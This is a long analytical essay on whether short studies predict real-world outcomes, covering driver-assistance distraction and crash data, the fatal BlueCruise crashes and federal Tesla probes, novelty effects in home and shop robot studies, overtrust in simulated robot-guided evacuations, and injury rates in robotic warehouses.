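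Manual driving offers a rough way to separate these explanations. Getting used to the car and forgetting the cameras should both affect manual driving, whereas complacency about the assistant should appear only when the assistant is on. In the Volvo trial, we can therefore subtract the change in manual driving from the change with Pilot Assist:

- Group A: (18.8 − 5.7) − (16.8 − 12.1) = 8.4 percentage points
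- Group B: (24.7 − 7.4) − (9.6 − 12.8) = 20.5 percentage points
- Group C: (33.7 − 31.8) − (18.7 − 15.2) = −1.6 percentage points

By this estimate, Pilot Assist accounted for about two-thirds of group A's increase and all of group B's. In group C, distraction increased slightly more in manual driving, as one would expect if the drivers were still getting used to the cameras or the car but had already adapted to the assistant. The commuters in Salt Lake City had no detectable extra increase with the assistant. Since the figures for groups A and B depend on an hour or less of assisted driving late in the study, the evidence for an effect specific to the assistant is suggestive at best.

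The subtraction also assumes that forgetting the cameras has the same effect with and without the assistant, which may be false. A driver who no longer minds being filmed may pick up the phone mainly when the car is steering, because that seems safer. Distraction would then grow faster with the assistant even if the driver's opinion of it never changed.

The Tesla results point more clearly to learning. If drivers had only forgotten the cameras, they should have triggered more reminders of every kind, but silent reminders became more common while escalated ones became rarer, so drivers must have learned something about the reminders. Part of this was probably just getting used to the car, since a beginner may not notice a silent icon on an unfamiliar screen or may not know that a slight turn of the wheel will dismiss it. Mueller and colleagues say they could not separate familiarity with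 Autopilot from familiarity with the Tesla.

None of the road trials can establish complacency in the strict sense, because none measured how often the assistant failed in ways that endangered the driver. The commuters used the assistant less in bad conditions, which suggests that they had a fair idea of its limits. The films show that drivers look away and use their hands for other things, but not whether this leads to more crashes.

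A carmaker that wants to fix the problem needs to know which explanation is right. If the assistant makes people complacent, the carmaker should change the assistant, but if the cameras were keeping people on their best behaviour at first, there was never a decline to fix. The explanation matters much less for predicting how distracted drivers will be in ordinary use. Owners know their cars well and usually have no researcher's camera pointed at them, so the last weeks of a trial are a better guide than the first under any of the three explanations.

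To find out which explanation is right, researchers could lend people a car with the cameras running from the start, but leave the assistant off for the first month and switch it on for the second. By then drivers would be used to the car and the cameras, so a further rise in distraction over the following weeks would be much harder to attribute to growing familiarity with either.

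## Did studies of drivers predict crashes?

Researchers who film drivers mostly record glances, phone use and hands on the wheel, because a trial with thirty drivers is far too small to measure crash rates. But looking away more makes drivers less safe only if it leads to more crashes or worse ones. Tests of earlier safety features predicted crashes poorly for anti-lock brakes and well for automatic emergency braking.

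### Anti-lock brakes and emergency braking

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard. On test tracks, drivers with these brakes could still steer during an emergency stop, and they usually stopped sooner on wet surfaces, so fewer crashes seemed likely.

In *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared taxis at a Munich company that had fitted anti-lock brakes to only some of its otherwise identical cars. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not significant. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The drivers seem to have responded to the better brakes by driving less carefully, which is a classic example of behavioural adaptation.

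National statistics were more favorable to antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang (2009), a US government study of crashes from 1995 to 2007, found that the brakes reduced cars' involvement in non-fatal crashes by 6% but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. One possible reason for the rise is that a driver who brakes and swerves in a panic can now steer off the road instead of skidding straight ahead. Track tests had correctly measured how the brakes worked, but they couldn't show how people would drive once their cars had them.

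Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted enough. Cicchino (2017), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported a similar benefit from a much larger set of crashes. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023, but only 9% for frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

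Behavioural adaptation may matter less with emergency braking because drivers gain so little by relying on it. Emergency braking acts rarely and unpleasantly, whereas drivers feel better brakes at every stop. A Level 2 assistant is more like anti-lock brakes, since drivers notice it on every trip and can use the attention it frees for something else.

### Crash rates of cars with partial automation

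*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarises research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) on partial automation (Level 2). In 2021, Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino were unsure whether automated lane keeping made cars any safer than collision warnings and emergency braking already did. In 2024, Cicchino compared the crash rates of cars with partial automation (Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017) with those of the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjustment for factors such as headlight ratings and visibility, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The IIHS concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience.

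Because this design compares cars that have the assistant with cars that don't, whether or not the assistant was on at the time, drivers who save it for easy roads can't make it look safer than it is. But people who pay for an expensive package may drive differently, and the package may include other features that prevent crashes, which is why the headlights mattered.

The design also dilutes any effect. Suppose 10% of a car's crashes would happen in places where its owner uses the assistant. Even if the assistant prevented 30% of those crashes, or caused 30% more, the car's overall crash rate would change by only 3%, which a study could easily miss. The result is decent evidence that partial automation did not produce a benefit as large as that of emergency braking, but weak evidence that the assistant makes no difference while it is on. The cars are also several generations old now.

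Comparing only the distance driven with the assistant on avoids the dilution, but it brings back the problem of easy roads. In this invented example, the assistant has no effect on safety.

| | Assistant on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 18 crashes in 90 million km | 4 crashes in 20 million km |
| City streets | 10 crashes in 10 million km | 80 crashes in 80 million km |
| All roads | 28 crashes in 100 million km | 84 crashes in 100 million km |

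The crash rate on each kind of road is the same with and without the assistant, but a carmaker that published only the bottom row could advertise the assistant as three times as safe as a human driver. Carmakers' safety statistics are currently disputed in the United States. In a June letter to the federal regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claims that its system is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading".

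### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that was standing still in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just avoided it by changing lanes.

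A camera on the steering column tracked the Ford driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, probably for directions to a charging station. He looked at the road for one second in total, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

Ford's system counted a driver as distracted if he looked away for more than five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The driver had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that also add up short glances away from the road and warn the driver when they total ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only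 a two-second look at the road restarts that count. A system built to this rule might well have warned him again.

Laboratory studies had already shown why a very short glance at an unexpected hazard is not enough, although they could not have predicted how often Mach-E owners would crash. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, people could detect obvious road hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second when half of the clips contained one. In another, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked up from a display inside the car. Drivers who had looked down for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and never crashed, while those who had looked down for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2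 seconds and sometimes crashed.

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit two stationary cars in a roadworks zone in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. This time the monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph from the same camera showed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified this as looking at the road.

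The system measured the direction of the driver's gaze rather than attention to the road, which is a failure of construct validity. A researcher who relied on a similar camera in a field trial could mistakenly report that drivers were watching the road when they were reading messages.

The Mach-E's collision warning and emergency braking had done well in safety ratings, but the tests of emergency braking with a stopped car ahead went up to only 25 mph in the US and about 50 mph in Europe. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speeds. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control also ignores stationary vehicles by design, because it might otherwise brake for a road sign or a bridge. The owner's manual did not mention this. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new and driven it for almost 12,000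 miles. In that time he could have seen it slow down for moving traffic hundreds of times without learning that it would not do so for a parked car. A new US standard will require emergency braking to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph, but most cars do not have to comply until September 2029.

### What investigators can learn from a crash

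An investigation can establish that a particular chain of events is possible. The San Antonio investigation showed that a monitoring system can classify a driver as attentive when the driver isn't watching the road.

The NTSB also concluded that both Ford drivers had relied too much on the automation. This is plausible, especially for the San Antonio driver, who knew the system well and had ignored the road for most of half a minute. But people also stare at navigation screens when driving manually, so we can't know whether this driver would have done the same with BlueCruise off. The causes are even harder to separate in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit, and the car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

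Crash investigations can't show how often such things happen, because they cover only drives that ended in a crash. In the United States, even the count of crashes is unreliable. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each.

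Tesla's systems may crash more often, or people may use them more, but the NTSB thinks the gap in reported crashes is too large for differences between the systems to explain. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Ranking carmakers by these reports would penalise those that are best at detecting their own crashes.

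In 2017, the NTSB recommended that carmakers report how many miles people drive with automation on. NHTSA never required this, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding automation data to what cars' crash recorders must store.

### Federal investigations of Tesla

Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The agency also investigates possible defects in whole models. One such investigation concerns how Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name, behaves in glare, fog and dust.

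NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras could no longer see properly, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Most takeover experiments measure how drivers respond to an alarm, so they leave out failures like these. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

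According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA upgraded this investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that usually comes before a recall. NHTSA's latest published step is a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, NHTSA asks for the total distance driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot, with cruise control and manually. These totals would supply the missing denominator. However, NHTSA does not ask Tesla to break them down by road type or weather, so a comparison based on them alone could be as misleading as the bottom row of the table above.

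NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate investigation into offences such as driving through red lights, covering about 2.9 million cars. The investigation shows how much work it takes to count incidents that don't end in a crash. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA granted the extension (NHTSA, 2026).

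Reports of individual crashes also need careful reading. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes new cases from federal records, but the records are partly redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about the cause. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that investigators found the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD. Under the 30-second rule, a crash can count as involving the assistant even if the driver had already taken over.

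### When does looking away cause a crash?

The link between attention and crashes is well established in manual driving. Klauer and colleagues (2006) analysed data from 100 cars in everyday use and found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds in total within a short period at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Most of these events were near-crashes, but the same behaviour probably affects the risk of crashes too.

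It doesn't follow that looking away is equally dangerous when a car is steering and braking for itself. Someone could reasonably argue that drivers with an assistant can afford to be more distracted, because the car covers for them. The argument is easier to assess as a formula:

crashes per hour = h × q × m

where h is the number of hazards per hour, q is the chance that the car fails to deal with a hazard, and m is the chance that the driver then fails as well. In a car with no automation, q is 1. If an assistant makes drivers three times as likely to miss a hazard, they are still safer overall as long as the car deals with more than two-thirds of the hazards by itself.

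The value of q varies greatly between hazards. It may be tiny for a car ahead that slows down, which the assistant handles routinely, and close to 1 for a stationary car approached at 75 mph at night. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that in a million hours of motorway driving people meet 100,000 cars that slow down sharply and 100 that are stationary in their lane. Manual drivers fail to react to 0.01% of the slowing cars and 2% of the stationary ones, and drivers with the assistant fail three times as often in both cases. The assistant handles 99% of the slowing cars and none of the stationary ones. Emergency braking prevents half of the remaining collisions with slowing cars and none of those with stationary cars.

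| Crashes per million hours | Slowing car | Stationary car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, no emergency braking | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Manual driving with emergency braking | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Assistant with emergency braking | 0.15 | 6 | 6.15 |

Together, the assistant and emergency braking nearly halve crashes compared with an old car, but adding the assistant to a modern car that already has emergency braking reduces them by only 12%, which would be hard to detect in insurers' data. Crashes into stationary cars triple, and these happen at full speed. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. Deaths could therefore rise even if the total number of crashes fell.

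So the same system could distract drivers in field trials, show little added benefit in insurers' data and still be involved in crashes like those with BlueCruise. The argument that the car makes up for the driver's lapses is probably right for most lapses, but it fails for hazards the car can't handle, which are the main reason the driver is there.

To find out how dangerous distraction is while a driving assistant is on, researchers would need recordings of drivers' eyes in the seconds before many crashes, and in uneventful moments on the same kinds of road, at similar speeds and in similar light. If drivers looked away more before the crashes, distraction probably contributed. Making this comparison separately for assisted and manual driving would show how much of the danger the assistant removes. The recordings would have to show whether drivers were looking at the road or at a phone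 held in front of it, and cover more than the five seconds that Ford's system saved.

Whether the assistant makes cars safer overall is a separate question, best answered by an experiment. A carmaker could choose at random which new cars receive the assistant immediately and which receive it by software update a year or two later, then compare all crashes in the two groups. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a 20% reduction, the experiment would need about 350 crashes in the group without the assistant. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so for fatal crashes this means 35 billion miles in each group. A fleet of 2.4 million cars averaging 10,000 miles each per year would take about three years to cover the combined 70 billion miles. Crashes that set off an airbag are far more common, so the experiment could give an answer for those much sooner.

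## Do short experiments with robots predict how people treat robots that stay?

Most people who try a driving assistant have driven for years, but many participants in robot studies have never encountered a robot before. Their first hour with one is a poor guide to how much they would use or enjoy it a few months later. It is less clear whether short studies can predict trust in an emergency, because experiments have produced conflicting results. Laboratory tests of how people and robots share a space may also miss the pace of work, a large source of workplace injuries.

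### When the novelty wears off

Kanda and colleagues put a robot called Robovie in an elementary school classroom for nine weeks. According to *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), the children were excited at first and wanted to play with it, but they approached it less often as the weeks passed. They still had some interest towards the end, when they put together a shared description of the robot's personality without being asked. Adults lost interest much faster in another study, where they began to ignore a large guide robot in a hallway after a few days.

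Sung and colleagues gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance, and made 149 home visits over six months. At the two-week visit, most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of things they had done with the robot, but hardly any did at the last visit. One household had ticked 10 of the 11 activities after two weeks and none after six months, not even cleaning. Another left the Roomba alone for four months and began to use it regularly in the fifth, after taking it to a cottage.

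People's habits with the robot vacuum cleaner changed less between two months and six months than between two weeks and two months. Sung and colleagues concluded that a study of a household robot should last at least two months. That is a sensible minimum for a vacuum cleaner, but routines could have settled earlier, because the researchers made no visits between two weeks and two months. Technical problems became more common after the second month, so a two-month study may be too short to show how people cope with a robot that is wearing out.

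The study also shows how hard it is to find out what people do with a machine once they have stopped noticing it. One participant said she kept no more track of the Roomba than of her refrigerator. Some households felt guilty about neglecting the robot and talked about how often they should have used it. None of them reported feeling obliged to use it. One participant said she had forgotten that the Roomba came from the researchers until they arranged the last interview, but another was well aware of the study. When her Roomba broke down and the researchers suggested that she first try to fix it herself, she replied angrily that they must have programmed every household's robot to fail.

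In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected data six times. People's ratings of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers linked the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

Average ratings can also rise because people who disliked the robot stop answering questionnaires, even if nobody changes their mind. Long robot studies can lose many participants. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (Lim, Robb and colleagues, 2023), a robot barista served free coffee in a university common room for six weeks, but only 21 of the 53 people who signed up completed the surveys at both the start and the end. Among those 21, the average score for negative attitudes towards robots barely changed, from 2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale.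 The other 32, who include anyone who gave up on the robot, might have answered differently.

In shops, customers also differ in how often they meet the robot. Song, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, put a small talking robot in an Osaka bakery two days a week for six months. It recommended six of the shop's more than 50 kinds of bread. The robot had a lasting effect on what people bought only among customers who came every week.

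Song and colleagues point out that how many times a customer has met the robot matters more than how long the robot has been in the shop. A customer who first visits in the sixth month is as new to the robot as customers were in the first week. The same may be true of driving assistants, since the Volvo drivers who used Pilot Assist most were also the ones distracted from the start.

Regular customers may be more willing to try another kind of bread anyway, so the result doesn't prove that repeated meetings made the recommendations work. A hidden voice actor also spoke for the robot, as in other Wizard-of-Oz studies, and a fully automatic robot might have bored or annoyed the regulars much sooner.

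Novelty can also attract people a robot wasn't meant for. When researchers installed a robot in a small supermarket to recommend wine to buyers, the people who interacted with it had no intention of buying wine. Groups interacted with it more than individuals did. Customers' behaviour also suggested a very different opinion of the robot from the one they gave in surveys. The researchers suspected a novelty effect, which would explain these results fairly well. A group of friends may enjoy playing with a talking robot and rate it highly without having any use for it.

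Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, complains that robot researchers often assume their studies are ecologically valid, but allows that this may be reasonable for service robots. The supermarket and bakery studies are reasons for more caution, because even in a real shop, a short trial could still have misled the shopkeeper about who would use the robot or for how long.

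### Excitement, caution and clumsiness

Novelty is hard to correct for because it can raise or lower a measure such as minutes of use. People who are new to a robot may use it more because they are excited, or less because they are wary of it or are slow and make mistakes while learning the controls.

Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, found signs that people are more cautious around a robot at first. Twelve people came to a house near the University of Hertfordshire for eight one-hour sessions with a robot over five weeks. As it drove towards them, they pressed a button when it had come as close as they wanted. On average they let it come within 565 mm in the first week, 570 mm in the second and 514 mm in the fifth. The change just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066) and, with only twelve people, is suggestive at best.

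Some preferences from the first meeting also seemed to fade, though this may be because fewer people were tested later. In the first week, 33 people let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanoid one. In the second and fifth weeks, the difference was no longer significant, but only twelve people remained, and a study of twelve can easily miss a difference that a study of 33 detects. Among those twelve, the effect of appearance over all three tests was close to significance (p = 0.054), and its estimated size was no smaller than in the full group. These results therefore don't show that appearance stops mattering after a week.

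If excitement and unfamiliarity fade at different speeds, the results of a study can depend on its length in a surprising way. In this invented example, a household rates its robot out of ten after t weeks:

rating = 6 + 2 × 2^(−t/2) − 2 × 2^(−t/12)

The first term, 6, is the rating the household eventually settles on. The second is excitement, which adds two points at first and halves every two weeks. The third is unfamiliarity, which subtracts two points at first and halves every twelve weeks.

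| Weeks of use | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 5.0 |
| 26 | 5.6 |

The ratings fall and then rise, as they did in de Graaf and colleagues' study. A single, steadily fading novelty effect could not produce this pattern, because it would move the ratings in only one direction. In the example, a one-day study matches the long-term rating exactly by luck, while a six-week study is the furthest from it. Longer studies are usually better, but a study can still end after the excitement has worn off and before people have got used to the robot.

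Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard, a philosopher at Aarhus University, has argued that novelty is information as well as noise, though most researchers treat it only as noise to wait out or subtract. In *On the Novelty Effect in Human-Robot Interaction with Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard*, Nash (2019) summarises the idea that people make sense of something new by projecting it onto what they already know. Someone who has never seen a delivery robot might treat it as a toy, a pet or a postman. Their first reaction shows which, and a designer can use that to predict what they will expect the robot to do.

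Whether a robot's novelty makes a short experiment misleading depends on who will use the robot. The owner of a robot vacuum gets used to it within a few weeks and keeps it for years, so first reactions matter little in the long run. But hotel guests might first encounter an evacuation robot during a fire. Experiments with first-time users are appropriate for studying how those guests would react, provided that the other conditions resemble a fire.

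### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) simulated a fire about as realistically as an ethics board is likely to allow. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the real purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

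When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they had come in, through a doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly.

The other volunteers took part in variations. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but these volunteers also followed it in the emergency. Gizmodo describes another variation, in which the robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

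The researchers interpreted these results as overtrust and suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. That may be right, but following the robot in the main experiment was not obviously a mistake. The hallway back to the entrance had smoke in it, and the robot was pointing towards a real exit. As Gizmodo notes, people may have assumed it was programmed to send them to the best one. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

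The volunteers may also have behaved differently than they would in a real fire because they knew they were in an experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether some volunteers felt no real danger, were being polite or wanted to complete the experiment. These are the demand characteristics that Orne described. The two people who stood next to the robot until someone fetched them look more like participants waiting for instructions than people who believed they were in danger.

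The same group had obtained quite different results with computer simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual building twice. Before each attempt, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot either went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit. It behaved the same way in the second round, but participants did not know this when they chose.

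The researchers ran two versions. In the first, participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, the screen announced an emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows how many people followed the robot after seeing it do well or badly. For the online versions, it includes only people who chose the robot in the first round.

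| Experiment | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online, cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Online, pretend emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Staged fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Bad guidance deterred about half of the people in the pretend emergency from following the robot, but it deterred nobody in the staged fire. The small number of people in the staged fire can't explain the difference. All 13 who had seen the robot fail still followed it, so we can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would do the same.

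The researchers wrote the emergency version because they thought the bonus was a poor substitute for danger. In the bonus version, people's stated trust in the robot fell by 53% after bad guidance, but most of them still used it again. In the emergency version, trust fell by the same amount and use fell with it, which the researchers took as a sign that participants were taking the risk seriously. The emergency story made the online experiment look more realistic, but the bonus version came closer to what people did in the staged fire, when there was smoke in the hallway.

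One reason may be that the online participants had time to think. They chose or rejected the robot on a separate screen, after reading that people with a bad guide typically did not survive. In the staged fire, participants opened a door and had to react to a robot already pointing the way. The robot's earlier failures also differed. Online, it had failed at the same task people needed it for again, and some of them had "died" as a result. In the building, it had only been slow to find a conference room, and people may have thought that a robot built for emergencies would do better in one.

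Novelty also affected people's choices online. In both versions, curiosity was the most common of the reasons the researchers list for choosing a robot that had already failed. Someone in a burning building is unlikely to follow a failed robot out of curiosity.

Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether virtual or physical simulations are closer to a real emergency. The smoke and the physical robot are good reasons to prefer the staged fire, but a researcher was nearby and the building was not on fire. Other evidence doesn't settle the question. Wagner knew of only one experiment outside his own group in which a physical robot guided people in a simulated evacuation. In that experiment, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot got only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

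Virtual reality may offer a compromise. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues introduce participants to a physical robot, then give them a headset in which a copy of the robot shows them round a virtual university and makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then attacks. The robot tells participants to hide, and later leads them away from nearby exits and towards the shooter. To reduce demand characteristics, the robot has earlier reminded them that they can go anywhere and leave through any exit.

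Holbrook and colleagues say that people in this simulation behave much as people did in the earlier physical studies, but they give no figures. If so, running the online experiments on a computer was probably not their main problem. But Wagner worked on both the staged fire and the virtual attack, so the comparison is not an independent check, and both are still simulations.

None of these studies tested people who had worked alongside the robot for a year. An office might keep an evacuation robot for a decade before a fire. By then the staff may have stopped noticing it, as people did with the guide robot in the hallway, or seen it get stuck at the same corner every week. The staged fire is good evidence that people can follow a robot they have just seen fail, but a building owner has little evidence for estimating what share of the staff would follow the office's robot.

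### A robot at the dormitory door

A field experiment at Harvard avoided one weakness of the staged fire, because the people in it did not know they were in a study. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories. As people approached, the robot, controlled by a hidden operator, asked them to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

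| Situation | Helped the robot |
|---|---|
| Person alone, robot asks to go in | 3 of 16 |
| Group, robot asks to go in | 10 of 14 |
| Person alone, robot carries cookies and says it is making a delivery | 16 of 21 |
| Person alone, robot asks to go out | 4 of 10 |

Disguising the robot as a delivery robot, with a box of cookies and the logo of a company that did not exist, made a very large difference. This fits Smedegaard's idea of novelty, since people who had probably never met such a robot could now treat it as something familiar. The sign on the evacuation robot may have worked similarly. According to Booth and colleagues, several people who followed that robot gave the sign as a reason.

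Fifteen individuals or groups mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them helped it anyway. Harvard's engineering school reports that only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter. The students may have helped out of politeness rather than trust. The experiment had no human visitor for comparison, so we can't conclude from it that people are more careless with robots than with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

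In terms of List's formula, the experiment removed most of the gap due to people knowing they are being studied, and much of the gap due to people choosing to take part, since they joined by walking up to a door. It also used real residents at their own front door. The remaining gap was due to the robot's novelty. Some students came back with friends to look at it, and the researchers had to exclude about ten people who had already heard about the study.

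It is hard to guess how a year of daily deliveries would change the results. Residents might hold the door without thinking, or get tired of helping and walk past. They might also learn what a real delivery robot looks like and become suspicious of others. The experiment is strong evidence that a stranger with a robot and a box of cookies could get into a dormitory, and for a security officer that may be enough. The 76% figure for the disguised robot is less certain. Even for students meeting it for the first time, 16 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 92%.

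### Injuries in robotic warehouses

In a workplace, the most obvious danger from a robot is that it will hit someone. Researchers can study this directly in a laboratory by measuring how hard a machine can press on a person before it causes pain, or how close people let it come. If Koay and colleagues' result is real, people let a robot come about 5 cm closer once they are used to it. A robot moving at half a metre per second would then have a tenth of a second less to stop. An engineer could allow for this small change with a slightly larger safety margin.

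Field data suggest that collisions are only part of the problem. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020. According to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, severe injuries were 40% lower with robots, but less serious ones rose sharply. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The robots seem to have taken over some of the most dangerous tasks, as their makers promised.

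The most likely reason for the rise in minor injuries is that robots changed the work left for people. When a robot brings the shelves to a worker, the worker no longer walks between them and can pick items almost without a pause. TechHQ's *Are industrial robots safe alongside humans?* reports that pickers at one Amazon warehouse said their target had risen from 100 to 400 items an hour. In Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020), a reporter who had obtained Amazon's injury records said the company had spent a lot of money on technological fixes that did not address the workload. Most of the injuries in those records were related to repetitive stress.

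The effect of pace is easy to calculate:

injuries per hour = items per hour × injuries per item

Suppose the robots make each item half as likely to cause a strain, because workers don't have to bend or reach as far. If the target rises from 100 to 400 items an hour, workers will suffer twice as many strains per hour (4 × 0.5 = 2). A laboratory study that measured the risk of strain from picking one item would correctly find that the robots had made the task safer, and the company could truthfully report that strains per item had halved.

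Drivers with anti-lock brakes used some of the extra safety to drive less carefully. Something similar happens in warehouses with robots, but there the managers do most of the adapting, and the workers get hurt. An experiment that observes how workers behave around a robot would miss this problem if the experimenter, rather than a manager, set the pace of work.

According to Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, company records for 2016 to 2019 showed that serious injuries were more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. This seems to contradict the 40% reduction that Burtch and colleagues found over nearly the same years. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable incidents and of injuries that led to missed work than its other sites.

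Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as serious. Repetitive strain can keep someone off work for weeks, so one analyst might count it as a serious injury while another counts only broken bones and bad falls. Suppose a warehouse has 10 severe injuries and 100 minor ones a year, and robots reduce the severe ones by 40% but increase the minor ones by 50%. The warehouse would then have 6 severe injuries and 150 minor ones, and the total would rise from 110 to 156. An analyst who counts the worst of the strains as serious could find that serious injuries had risen too.

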